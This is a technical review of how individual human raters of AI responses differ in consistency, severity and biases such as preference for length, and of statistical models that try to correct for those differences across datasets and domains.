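Because everyone in PluriHarms rated the same prompts, researchers can tell a strict rater from one who happened to see worse material. Individual habits help predict the scores. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1, a language model, 100 of a person's ratings, it predicted that person's other 50 with an average error of about 20 points. With the group's average ratings instead, the error was about 25 points. Some of this gain may come simply from learning how high the person tends to score. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3 per cent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the researchers also allowed for combinations of traits.

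Neither dataset covers several domains in the sense needed to correct a rater. PluriHarms raters all did one task, and PRISM conversations were short chats that, together with a survey, took a person 70 minutes.

### Different scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues used both datasets to check how consistently each person rated similar prompts. To find these prompts, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They counted two prompts as similar if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent).

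The PRISM figure is doubtful. An appendix to the same paper reports that 54.9 per cent of 43,933 similar pairs were inconsistent at the same threshold, and that the typical rater's rate was 56.4 per cent. The paper also gives an average difference of 23.7 points across all pairs. If only a fifth of the pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by over 60 points on average to produce that overall average, so the appendix's higher percentage is easier to believe.

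But neither percentage shows how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers matched prompts, not answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the rest, people gave different scores to different answers, as PRISM had asked them to do. In PluriHarms, where people rate the prompts themselves, two prompts with a similarity of 0.7 can still differ in how harmful they are. For example, both prompts in one pair are about winning children's trust online, but one concerns children under 12 and the other teenagers aged 14 to 16.

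### The same item twice

The same model had written both answers in 44 of the 65 cases with identical answers. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference, since it is hard to imagine a strong view about a greeting. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one could see as balanced or evasive. They attributed four cases to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

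These cases show that people can contradict themselves badly, but not how often, because the researchers selected only repeats that differed by at least 15 points. The scores may also depend on the other answers a person saw. A plain greeting might score 100 next to three poor replies and 50 next to three better ones, even if the rater's taste stayed the same.

Researchers can estimate how often raters agree with themselves by having them judge the same items twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters judged 75 pairs of responses again in a second session and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 74 per cent when their first preference had been strong and 59 per cent when it had been slight. A rater who picks their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time would also agree with themselves 68 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In *Measuring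 Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated a set of images again after six months. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

These raters' choices were far from random, but a single label is a noisy record of what a rater prefers. The figures combine every reason for a choice, so they don't show whether any particular bias recurred the second time.

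### Seven pairs of prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms to test whether wording affects harm ratings. The analysis used only seven pairs of prompts, and a single researcher judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words.

| Subject of the prompts | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
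|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

One rater gave the two reactor prompts scores of 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such differences to framing, but the averages support this only for the reactor pair. A framing effect would push most raters in the same direction. More than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points between the two app prompts, yet the average barely moved, so increases and decreases must have roughly cancelled out. The average does fall by 15 points between the reactor prompts, but the first mentions ignoring alarms and the second maximising power output, so some raters may have thought the second request really was less dangerous.

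### Removing the inconsistent raters

The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. For this, the researchers used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random

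A value below 1 means that the rater scores prompts on one theme more alike than a random mix of prompts. The researchers split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, using a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from all raters, removing the less consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11 per cent. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published figure probably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent.

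Even the 11 per cent may not all be due to inconsistency. Two random groups of five people will sometimes disagree about a borderline prompt, and PluriHarms deliberately includes many such prompts. A fair test would compare the 17 flips with the number of flips between two randomly chosen halves. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average scores, so removing one half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

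More consistent raters gave higher harm scores, with a correlation of −.65 between a rater's inconsistency and average score. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive. But the scale's upper limit of 100 may produce some of this correlation. Suppose a lenient rater gives five prompts about self-harm 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. Without the limit, a rater who sees the same differences but is 30 points stricter would give 70, 80, 90, 100 and 110. With it, the last two scores are both 100 and the variance falls from 200 to 136, so the strict rater looks more consistent. Dividing by the variance of a random mix of prompts doesn't fully correct for this, because the mix also includes harmless prompts, whose scores are far below the limit.

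The measure can also penalise good judgement. If a theme includes both mild and severe prompts, a rater who scores them by severity will have a higher variance than one who gives every prompt 80.

The researchers could not identify inconsistent raters in advance, as developers might hope to do. They tested 14 predictors, including age, education, politics and psychological scores, on 97 raters. The effects were small, and none was significant at the 5 per cent level. They conclude that inconsistency is "not a stable individual trait that can be predicted ex ante".

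The results support the claim about prediction better than the claim about stability. Demographic data also explained little of the lasting differences in how people answer surveys. In the same analysis, the variance was .036 between themes, .008 between raters and .026 for everything else. These figures imply a correlation of about .24 between a rater's inconsistency on one theme and on another (.008/(.008 + .026)), which is higher than the typical correlation between two anchoring questions. Some prompts belong to several themes, which probably inflates the .24. Each person also rated each prompt only once, so nobody knows whether the same people would be inconsistent a month later.

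### What sways raters

A bias shifts ratings in a particular direction, unlike inconsistency, which includes random error. Researchers have found several features that bias people who rate AI responses, but have mostly measured the effect on raters as a group.

Length is the best-studied feature. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers from the first turns of PRISM conversations. They compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for other features of the text, the model that wrote each answer and its position on the screen. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on average, despite the 50-word limit. Other preference data show similar group effects. In *Dataset Featurization* (2025), being "longer and more detailed" is among the strongest positive predictors of preference in the SHP dataset. *JudgmentBench*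 (2026) reports that word count, headings and other surface features together partly predict people's choices. Rewarding length is not always an error, since a longer answer may contain more useful information, and PRISM raters described longer answers as more factual and informative.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much the effect of length on ratings varies between people. In units of the standard deviation of each person's own ratings, the average effect was 0.23, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers. Simulations without real differences between people never produced a result nearly as strong. People who commented in other conversations that they wanted shorter answers also gave length less weight, which fits the finding.

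Yet the researchers could hardly measure how much any feature influenced a particular rater. They split each rater's conversations into random halves and estimated the influence of twelve features in each half. The two estimates correlated at only .02 on average. In simulations where raters really differed by the estimated amount, the correlation for length was .044. If three conversations give a reliability of .044, then by the Spearman–Brown formula it would take about 150 to reach .70, although a better estimation method might need fewer. PRISM raters had a median of six. Accordingly, no kind of personal information improved predictions of which answer a rater would prefer by more than 0.13 percentage points.

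The evidence on confident tone covers only averages across people. Chen and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hosking and others in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. In the experiment by Park and colleagues described earlier, each worker read only one explanation, so individual scores can't be calculated.

Research on whether raters favour agreement with the user's views has also measured only the average effect. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) uses GPT-4 to label the features of responses in 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset of human preferences. Raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. The analysis measured explicit and implicit agreement separately, but their effects were hard to separate statistically, so the estimated size of either one may be unreliable. Because the analysis pools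 all raters, it can't show whether some reward agreement more than others. Any such difference might also vary by topic, as myside bias seems to.

Little is known about how presentation order affects individual raters. Chen and colleagues adjusted for each answer's position on the screen but did not estimate its effect on each person. Ghafouri and colleagues propose a simple test in which a rater sees the same two responses twice, in opposite orders, but they report no results from it.

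The evidence on wording is weaker still. In a survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, 15 people each rated both versions of two differently worded prompts, so this effect was measured per person. Two of them (about 13 per cent) changed a score by 15 points or more. That is hard to reconcile with the reported average shift of 17.7 points, because the other 13 people must all have moved by less than 15. The survey materials also included two versions of the instructions, one asking how much people "like" an answer and the other how much they "prefer" it, but the reported effects concern only the prompts.

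### Stress as a possible source of bias

A rater's judgement might also shift with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people under sustained stress at work, for instance from reading many prompts about abuse or suicide, come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They say they have no direct evidence for this hypothesis. Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain among content moderators, but there is much less evidence about people who compare AI responses.

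The concern is that such a bias would not average out. Suppose that a share *f* of labels comes from stressed raters, and that stress raises the probability of choosing the supportive response by δ. The probability in the pooled data then rises by:

shift = f × δ

If 20 per cent of labels come from stressed raters and δ is 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 percentage points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not change it. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rise from 50 to 53 per cent gives the supportive response a score 0.12 higher than the alternative. Further training can magnify this difference, in the ideal case multiplying the odds of the supportive response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If λ is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the odds more than triple.

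Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also make similar errors, which would make a large workforce less informative than the same number of independent raters. If judgements correlate at .10 within groups of 200 raters, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among raters in AI preference datasets, so the .10 is illustrative, as are the values of *f* and δ.

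If the hypothesis is right, raters' preference for supportive responses will grow as they see more distressing material. Testing this requires records of what each rater saw and when, which only the companies have. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk outline a pilot study on three versions of an open model, but it would test only whether they can measure the predicted style in a model's answers, not whether stress caused it. If stress does have this effect, a correction estimated in a rater's first week could be wrong a month later, even for the same kind of work.

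### Following raters across domains

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the same bias in the same AI raters across clearly different domains, such as medical answers and code. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Two years after PRISM, it brought back 530 participants for four trials, one for each of the original conversation types and one about emotional wellbeing. In each trial, participants talked with four models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on pooled PRISM ratings, and another was trained to adapt to the participant's own PRISM ratings. Participants preferred both to a generic model, but adapting to the individual worked only marginally better than using the pooled ratings.

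The gain may be small because people's tastes are mostly alike, because their tastes changed in two years, or because six conversations were too few to learn what a person likes. The very low correlations between halves of people's PRISM conversations make the last explanation plausible. In any case, a preference for one model over another doesn't show whether someone who rewarded length in 2023 still did so, or did so when the subject was their own wellbeing.

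The original PRISM data offer a hint that the effect of length on a rater carries over between topics. Chen and colleagues found lasting differences between raters in this effect, and their finding rests largely on comparisons between conversation types, because 12 of the 15 pairs of conversations from a rater with two of each type combine different types. But conversations about values and politics are much more similar to each other than either is to a computer program. The average effect was also 1.7 points stronger in conversations about controversial topics, so a single correction for length would not fit all types equally well.

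## Statistical models of the individual rater

A developer who knows which rater supplied each label can add terms for the rater to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each term describes one way raters may differ, such as carelessness, strictness or a preference for long answers. The developer estimates the term from some of a rater's labels and applies it to the rest, so all these models rely on the trait staying the same across the rater's labels.

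### Careful and careless raters

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published one of the oldest rater models in 1979. It applies to judgements that fall into categories, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and gives each rater a set of error rates:

error rate = P(rater k answers b, given that the correct answer is a)

The model does not require the correct answers in advance. The calculation starts from the majority verdict on each item and measures how often each rater disagrees with it. It then revises the verdicts, giving accurate raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Because each kind of mistake has its own rate, the model can describe a rater who calls 30 per cent of harmless prompts harmful but rarely misses a harmful one. It assumes that each rater's error rates are the same for every topic, and for both obvious and borderline items.

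Crowd-BT, from 2013, applies a similar idea to comparisons. As *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) explains, it adds one number between 0 and 1 for each rater, here written η:

P(rater k prefers A) = η × P(A preferred to B) + (1 − η) × P(B preferred to A)

A rater with an η of 1 follows the Bradley–Terry formula, one with 0.5 might as well toss a coin, and one with 0 reliably picks the wrong response. Other models multiply the difference in scores by a precision, γ:

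P(rater k prefers A) = σ(γ × (r(A) − r(B)))

A rater with a γ near zero answers almost at random, and the model gives their labels little weight, according to *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026).

The two formulas describe different kinds of unreliability. If A leads by two points, a rater with an η of 0.8 and a rater with a γ of 0.5 both choose A 73 per cent of the time. If A leads by six points, the first chooses it 80 per cent of the time and the second 95 per cent. Crowd-BT therefore suits raters who sometimes click without reading, and the precision model suits raters who read everything but can't see small differences. Both models assume a rater is equally reliable on all subjects, so a programmer who judges code well and medical answers badly would get one middling figure.

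Neither number has a direction, so neither can describe a bias toward long or confident answers. Using them can even strengthen a bias that most raters share. If eight in ten raters choose the longer of two equally good responses, a rater who ignores length will agree with the majority on only half of such pairs. The model may then score that rater as careless and give more weight to the others.

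### Severity and scale use

When raters give numerical scores, a model can also include how strict they are and how much of the scale they use. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, writes a rater's score for a response as:

score = α × r + β + random error

Here r is the reward model's score for the response. The offset β is low for a strict rater and high for a lenient one. The slope α is large for a rater who spreads scores widely and small for one who stays near the middle. The model assumes that α and β are the same for everything the rater scores.

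The offset disappears when one rater compares two responses:

(α × r(A) + β) − (α × r(B) + β) = α × (r(A) − r(B))

The slope remains, but if it is positive, the result has the same sign as r(A) − r(B). If A is worth 70 points and B 60, a strict rater with a slope of 0.5 and an offset of −10 gives them 25 and 20. A lenient rater with a slope of 1.2 and an offset of 5 gives them 89 and 77, so both raters prefer A.

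Severity and extreme responding, the scoring habits with the best evidence of persistence, therefore strongly affect numerical ratings but barely affect which response a preference label favors. If the strict rater had scored only A and the lenient rater only B, a developer who pooled the scores would have ranked B far ahead. Direct preference optimization avoids this problem because it trains on pairs and, as Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) point out in *BA-DPO*, cannot detect a shift that affects both responses in a pair equally.

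There are small exceptions. A rater so lenient that both responses reach the top of the scale will report a tie. If raters with different slopes make equally large random errors, those with smaller slopes will pick the worse response more often. In a comparison, the slope has the same effect as the precision γ, so it changes how much the developer learns from a label but not which response the rater favours on average.

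### Partial pooling

A rater who has scored only a few responses may look strict by chance. Partial pooling allows for this by mixing the rater's own figure with the group average:

estimate = ω × rater's own figure + (1 − ω) × group average

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true figures across raters, and V is the variance of the random error in this rater's figure. V shrinks as the rater supplies more data, so the weight ω rises toward 1. The weight has the same form as the formula for reliability, so the developer is in effect weighting a rater's own figure by its reliability.

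Raj's estimates for the PRISM dataset allow a worked example. The offsets have a variance of 115.7, which means that raters typically differ from the average by about 11 points out of 100. Single ratings scatter around the predicted score with a standard deviation of 23.5 points, or a variance of about 552. An invented rater's scores average 15 points below what the pooled model predicts. How strict the developer should consider this rater depends on the number of ratings:

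| Ratings | V | Weight on the rater's own figure | Estimated severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 552 | .17 | 2.6 points |
| 3 | 184 | .39 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 55 | .68 | 10.2 points |
| 50 | 11 | .91 | 13.7 points |

The same method shows why individual preferences for length are much harder to use. In the study of PRISM that estimated each person's response to length, three conversations gave a reliability of only .044, which implies about .08 for the six conversations a typical rater had. If a rater's own conversations suggested a length effect of 0.60, against an average of 0.23, partial pooling would put the estimate at 0.26. When estimating severity for the same people, who gave about 46 ratings each on average, it would put a weight of about .90 on each person's own ratings. PRISM therefore provides a lot of information about how strict each rater is, but almost none about their individual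 preference for long answers.

Partial pooling makes an unusual rater who has given few ratings, such as someone 30 points stricter than average, look much more ordinary than they are. Raj reports that the correction helped 72 per cent of raters and hurt 28 per cent, and recommends checking whether minority groups are among those it hurts.

### Testing the correction on PRISM

Raj trained a reward model on pooled PRISM preferences, then fitted an offset and a slope for each of 1,394 raters. Each fit used four-fifths of the rater's scores to predict the remaining fifth. The table gives the root-mean-square error (which counts large misses more heavily) on the 100-point scale.

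| Method | Error in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model's scores without correction | 27.13 |
| One offset and slope for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate offset and slope for each rater | 23.73 |
| Partial pooling | 23.33 |

Partial pooling reduced the error by 8.6 per cent compared with a single correction for everyone, which is close to the most one could expect. Most of the variation in PRISM scores comes from something other than a rater's general severity, so with the variances above, removing severity completely would lower the error from about 25.8 to 23.5 points, or about 9 per cent.

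Partial pooling was only slightly better than separate fits on the full dataset, but its advantage over them was larger when data were scarce. It outperformed the single correction once there were five ratings per rater, while separate fits needed 20 to match the single correction. With about three ratings per rater, partial pooling did worse than the single correction.

Most of the gain came from the offset, which corrects for severity. The offset alone reduced the error by 7.5 per cent, and adding the slope contributed about one percentage point more. The offset still helped when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information about the responses, because knowing a rater's average score helps predict their next one. PRISM raters judged different answers, so some of the variation in their averages may reflect those answers rather than severity.

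The correction left the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response unchanged at 68.3 per cent, as expected from the algebra. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, which would reverse that person's preferences, but this did not affect the measured accuracy. The Bradley–Terry loss, which also depends on how far apart the two scores are, fell by 5.7 per cent. The slopes must be responsible for this drop, because an offset cancels within a pair, although Raj attributes it to a minority of raters with unusual offsets.

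Raj also used corrected scores to relabel preference pairs, then trained new language models on those pairs. Accuracy on pairs from other raters rose by 8.8 percentage points with one base model and 12.9 with another. The new models had no information about those raters, so this is evidence that correcting for severity can clean up pooled data, but not that it helps predict an individual's preferences.

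The size of the gain depended on which ratings Raj held back. It fell from 8.6 to 7.6 per cent when the fit used each rater's earlier scores to predict later ones, and to 5.9 per cent when it predicted a whole conversation left out of the fit. Part of what looks like a rater's habit is therefore specific to a particular conversation. The test on later scores provides little evidence about slow changes, because each person spent only about 70 minutes taking part in PRISM. A fixed offset and slope also cannot represent the shifts within a rater that concern Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk.

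Demographic data could not replace a rater's own scores. Raj compared the offsets and slopes with age, gender, region, education, politics and English fluency. Only gender was clearly related to either, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variance in offsets.

On PluriHarms, where everyone rated the same prompts, the correction reduced the error by 9.7 per cent. It also helped with all three reward models that Raj tried on PRISM and PluriHarms. It failed badly with some models on HelpSteer2, a dataset that does not identify its raters, so Raj treated its five quality scales, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. For reward models trained to predict coherence, the correction cut the error on that scale by 42 per cent with one base model, but increased it by 171 per cent with Llama-3-8B and by 110 per cent with Yi-1.5-34B. The two failing models' predictions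 fell in a narrow range, which left little variation for fitting a slope. These failures are a reason to test the correction on each new reward model, but they did not involve individual raters, so they are not evidence that people's scoring habits are unstable.

MultiPref, in which real people compare two responses on a five-point scale, shows a more relevant limit of Raj's formula. From a short pilot, the formula forecast an 18 per cent improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.5 per cent. Raj attributes the gap to using a model designed for continuous scores on answers in five ordered categories.

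### A weight on length or another feature

To describe a rater who favours long answers, a model needs a term that differs between the two responses. Ferrara and colleagues add a weight θ for each rater:

P(rater k prefers A) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θ × (x(A) − x(B)))

Here x is 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it does not. If both responses have it, the extra term is zero. If only A has it, a positive θ makes the rater more likely to choose A. During training, the language model learns less about quality from a choice that θ already explains than from one that goes against the rater's bias. The statistical model assumes that the rater gives the feature the same weight whatever the subject.

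The labels reveal how raters differ from each other but not what they have in common. In the earlier example, one rater picked the confident response 90 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, although the responses were equally good. Three readings fit those choices equally well:

| Extra quality from confidence | First rater's θ | Second rater's θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
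| 2.2 | 0 | −2.2 |

In the last row, the first rater is unbiased and the second is biased against confidence. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of raters. If shared comparisons connect the raters, as shared candidates connected the examiners, the labels determine the difference between any two raters' weights but not the average weight. That average is the shared bias, so a developer has to set it another way, such as by keeping the rate at which the model showed the feature before training.

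Ferrara and colleagues first tried the method on 60 simulated raters, each with a known bias toward responses signed with certain names. With about 400 judgements per rater, the estimated weights correlated with the true ones at .95 for gender-coded names and .98 for race-coded names. On new pairs that differed in the race-coded name, the model predicted 75 per cent of the raters' choices with individual weights and 65 per cent with one weight for everybody. The simulation used the same formula to create and analyse the choices, so it shows that the method works if raters behave as the formula assumes.

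They then used MultiPref, which has about 136 judgements from each of 227 real raters. Raters chose the longer response 73 per cent of the time when it was at least one and a half times as long as the other. Ordinary direct preference optimization made a small language model's answers 96 tokens (word fragments) longer. Using a single weight shared by all raters removed 45 per cent of that increase. Adding an individual deviation for each rater removed 51 per cent, but the difference was within the margin of error. With a larger model, the shared weight alone removed 50 per cent and adding individual deviations removed 46 per cent.

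Giving each rater a separate weight, without a shared average, removed only 17 per cent of the increase. When Ferrara and colleagues assigned the labels to raters at random, separate weights removed 16 per cent, so knowing who the raters were made almost no difference. Each weight was fitted to only one person's labels, so the average of the weights changed slowly.

The raters in MultiPref may still have differed in how much they liked length. The language model never receives any information about the rater, so only the average bias can affect the answers it learns to write. Differences between raters would matter for predicting a particular person's next choice, but Ferrara and colleagues tested that only on simulated raters. For training one model for everyone, the shared weight provided nearly all the benefit.

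### Learning preferences without naming the features

A developer may not know which features matter to a rater. Recent personalised reward models therefore learn them from the choices. One approach gives each rater an embedding that places people with similar choices close together. The reward for rater u might then be:

reward = w₁ × f₁(response) + w₂ × f₂(response) + …

All raters share the functions f, which the model learns from everyone's data, but each rater has their own weights w. A related approach sorts raters into types, or treats each person as a mixture of a few types. Using a fixed embedding assumes that a person's tastes are the same for every prompt, and using a fixed type assumes that the person stays in the same group.

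Groups of raters with different biases can be hard to find even when they exist. The 60 simulated raters formed three equal groups, one of which had the opposite bias on race-coded names. A method designed to find such groups put 54 to 58 of the 60 raters into a single group.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each rater's weights into a part shared by all raters and an individual part, then tests whether deleting the individual part makes predictions worse. On the Community Alignment dataset, where the 200 raters studied had a median of 225 labelled pairs each, deleting it changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The individual part did not improve predictions even for the 37 raters with at least 250 pairs. For new raters, a fit based on five pairs was 1.2 points less accurate than the shared weights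 alone. The result was the same on the PRISM dataset.

When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, with half the raters for it and half against, the method detected the raters' individual preferences and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. Real preferences may still be weaker than the artificial ones, or too complex for a weighted sum to capture.

Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the published code for LoRe, an earlier personalised model. The code presented preferred responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as programming lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response from the formatting alone. Accuracy was about 98 per cent with this error. When all responses had the same format, it fell to about 59 per cent, no better than the reward model that LoRe was supposed to improve.

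The strongest positive result comes from *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its model uses some of a person's past choices to generate a description of what that person seems to want in the present situation, then scores the responses against that description. The same person might want short answers while driving and expressive ones in a casual chat, so the method assumes only that past choices are a guide to what the person wants now, not that tastes are fixed.

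The percentages in the last row of the table are the share of trials in which people chose each model's opening answer from a set of four. The other rows give the share of preferences that a reward model predicted correctly.

| Study and data | Raters | Labels per rater | Pooled model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 131 | Median of 7 pairs | 67.2% | 72.7% |
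| Zhang and colleagues, PRISM | 723 | Median of 22 pairs | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | 200 | Median of 225 pairs | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Kirk and colleagues, PRISM-X | 530 | About 6 conversations | 28.5% | 31.8% |

Scoring each response 24 times and averaging the scores raised Zhang and colleagues' figures to 75.9 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 68.1 per cent on PRISM. Three earlier personalised models did 5 to 7 points worse than the pooled model on PRISM, so personalisation can easily make a model worse.

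Two features of the test favour personalisation. First, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), the source of the benchmark, describes filtering the data to keep prompts that an AI model considered suitable for personalisation and pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed, so the gains apply to unusually disputed pairs. Second, the personalised model reasons in writing before it scores and the pooled model does not, a difference that alone might improve accuracy. However, when Zhang and colleagues had the model rely on eight similar people's preferences instead of the rater's own, accuracy on PRISM fell to 57.7 per cent. The rater's own history evidently contained useful information, at least for a model built to depend on it.

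PRISM-X had people judge finished chat models rather than reward models. Participants rated conversations with the personalised model only 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than conversations with the pooled model. When they ranked all the models after talking to each one, the personalised and pooled models did not differ significantly in how often they came first.

Other encouraging results lack a pooled model for comparison. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons and then preferred answers tailored to them over ordinary GPT-4o answers 67 per cent of the time. Some of the changes may have been ones that most people like. Some experiments in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) used existing reward models in place of people. A reward model gives the same response the same score every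 time, which makes its preferences much easier to learn than a person's.

### What the tests held out

To test these models, researchers usually hold out new items from the same raters, or new raters. Neither test shows whether a number estimated for a person in one domain applies to the same person in another. Raj held out later ratings and whole conversations, but never a domain. Zhang and colleagues tested their model on a different dataset, but it had different users, and AI models supplied the rankings that counted as correct. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports accuracy separately for art and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. The best model scores below 76 per cent in each area, but these separate scores don't measure transfer between areas.

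The dataset with the most labels per person covers a single task. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses this dataset, in which 40 raters each compared about 3,750 pairs of Reddit post summaries. That is enough to estimate a person's preference for length quite precisely, but only for summaries.

PRISM-X held out one domain, emotional wellbeing. The fine-tuned models' advantage over the generic one did not differ significantly between this domain and the other three. But that advantage came mostly from pooled preferences. The extra gain from individual data was so small overall that it could have disappeared in the new domain without being detected.

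In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a person's preferences in a written summary instead of numbers, based on choices such as which books or news stories they picked. They report that these summaries also improve predictions in other tasks and domains. However, the summaries describe interests and don't measure bias, so a developer can't use them to work out how much to subtract from that person's labels.

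## When a correction for a rater carries over to another domain

A developer who has estimated how much a confident tone sways one rater's judgements of medical answers may want to use that estimate to correct the rater's code labels too. Whether this helps depends on ρ, the correlation between raters' true biases in the old domain (A) and the new one (B), and on R, the reliability of the estimate in A.

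### How much of the estimate to use

Consider only how far a rater's bias lies from the group average, and suppose these deviations have the same variance, τ², in both domains. The developer has only an estimate of the rater's deviation in A, which includes random error. By the definition of reliability, R, the estimates have variance τ²/R, which is larger than τ².

If the developer corrects the rater's labels in B by *w* times the estimate, the variance of the bias that remains is:

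remaining variance = τ² × (1 − 2wρ + w²/R)

With no individual correction, *w* is 0 and the remaining variance is τ². The term 2wρ is the benefit from what the two domains share, and w²/R is the variance that the correction brings with it. The total is smallest when:

w = ρR

At this weight, the estimate explains a share ρ²R of the variance in B. Applying the full estimate (*w* = 1) leaves a variance in B of τ² × (1 − 2ρ + 1/R), which is lower than with no correction only if ρR is greater than one half.

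If ρ is .3 and R is .5, the best weight is .15, and the estimate explains 4.5 per cent of the variance in B. Full correction leaves 1 − 0.6 + 2 = 2.4 times the variance that the developer would have without correcting individuals.

Suppose the average rater has a 1.1-point pull toward confident answers in both medicine and code. The rater with a 2.2-point pull in medicine is then an estimated 1.1 points above average, so the developer should expect that rater to have a pull of 1.1 + .15 × 1.1, or about 1.3 points, in code. The average pull in code may differ from the average in medicine, so the developer still needs code labels from the group. If raters also vary more or less in code than in medicine, the developer has to multiply the .15 weight by the ratio of the standard deviation in code to the one in medicine.

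The table gives the variance that remains in B as a multiple of τ², so figures above 1 mean that the correction does harm.

| ρ | R | Best weight (ρR) | Remaining, best weight | Remaining, partial pooling | Remaining, full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .3 | .5 | .15 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| .3 | .9 | .27 | 0.92 | 1.36 | 1.51 |
| .6 | .5 | .30 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| .6 | .9 | .54 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
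| .9 | .5 | .45 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| .9 | .9 | .81 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Partial pooling uses the weight R, which is right only for new labels in the same domain. Substituting R for *w* gives 1 + R(1 − 2ρ), so a partially pooled correction helps in another domain only if ρ is above one half. When ρ is below one half, collecting more labels in A makes the correction more harmful, because the developer gives the estimate more weight.

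A few labels from the new domain (B) predict a rater's bias there better than many labels from the old one (A). If 100 labels in a domain give a reliability of .5, and the correlation between a rater's true biases in the two domains (ρ) is .3, ten labels in B predict the rater's bias there about as well as an unlimited number in A.

The developer may not need to estimate ρ and R separately. If the estimates in the two domains are equally reliable, their correlation, uncorrected for measurement error, is ρR, which is the best weight.

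### What averaging removes

The calculation so far concerns differences between raters. Suppose that raters on average give longer responses an extra 0.4 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between raters. Averaging 100 independent raters reduces the standard deviation to 0.6/√100, or 0.06 points, but leaves the shared bias at 0.4, which is enough for the longer of two equally good responses to win 60 per cent of the time. Even with three raters, the standard deviation of the average (0.35) is already smaller than the shared bias.

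A developer who trains one model on everyone's labels therefore gains little from correcting individual raters. Completely removing the individual part of the error would lower the expected squared error of the 100-rater average from 0.1636 to 0.16, about 2 per cent. In the PRISM data, a stronger pooled model improved Chen and colleagues' predictions of people's choices by 1.11 percentage points, while personal information improved them by at most 0.13 points.

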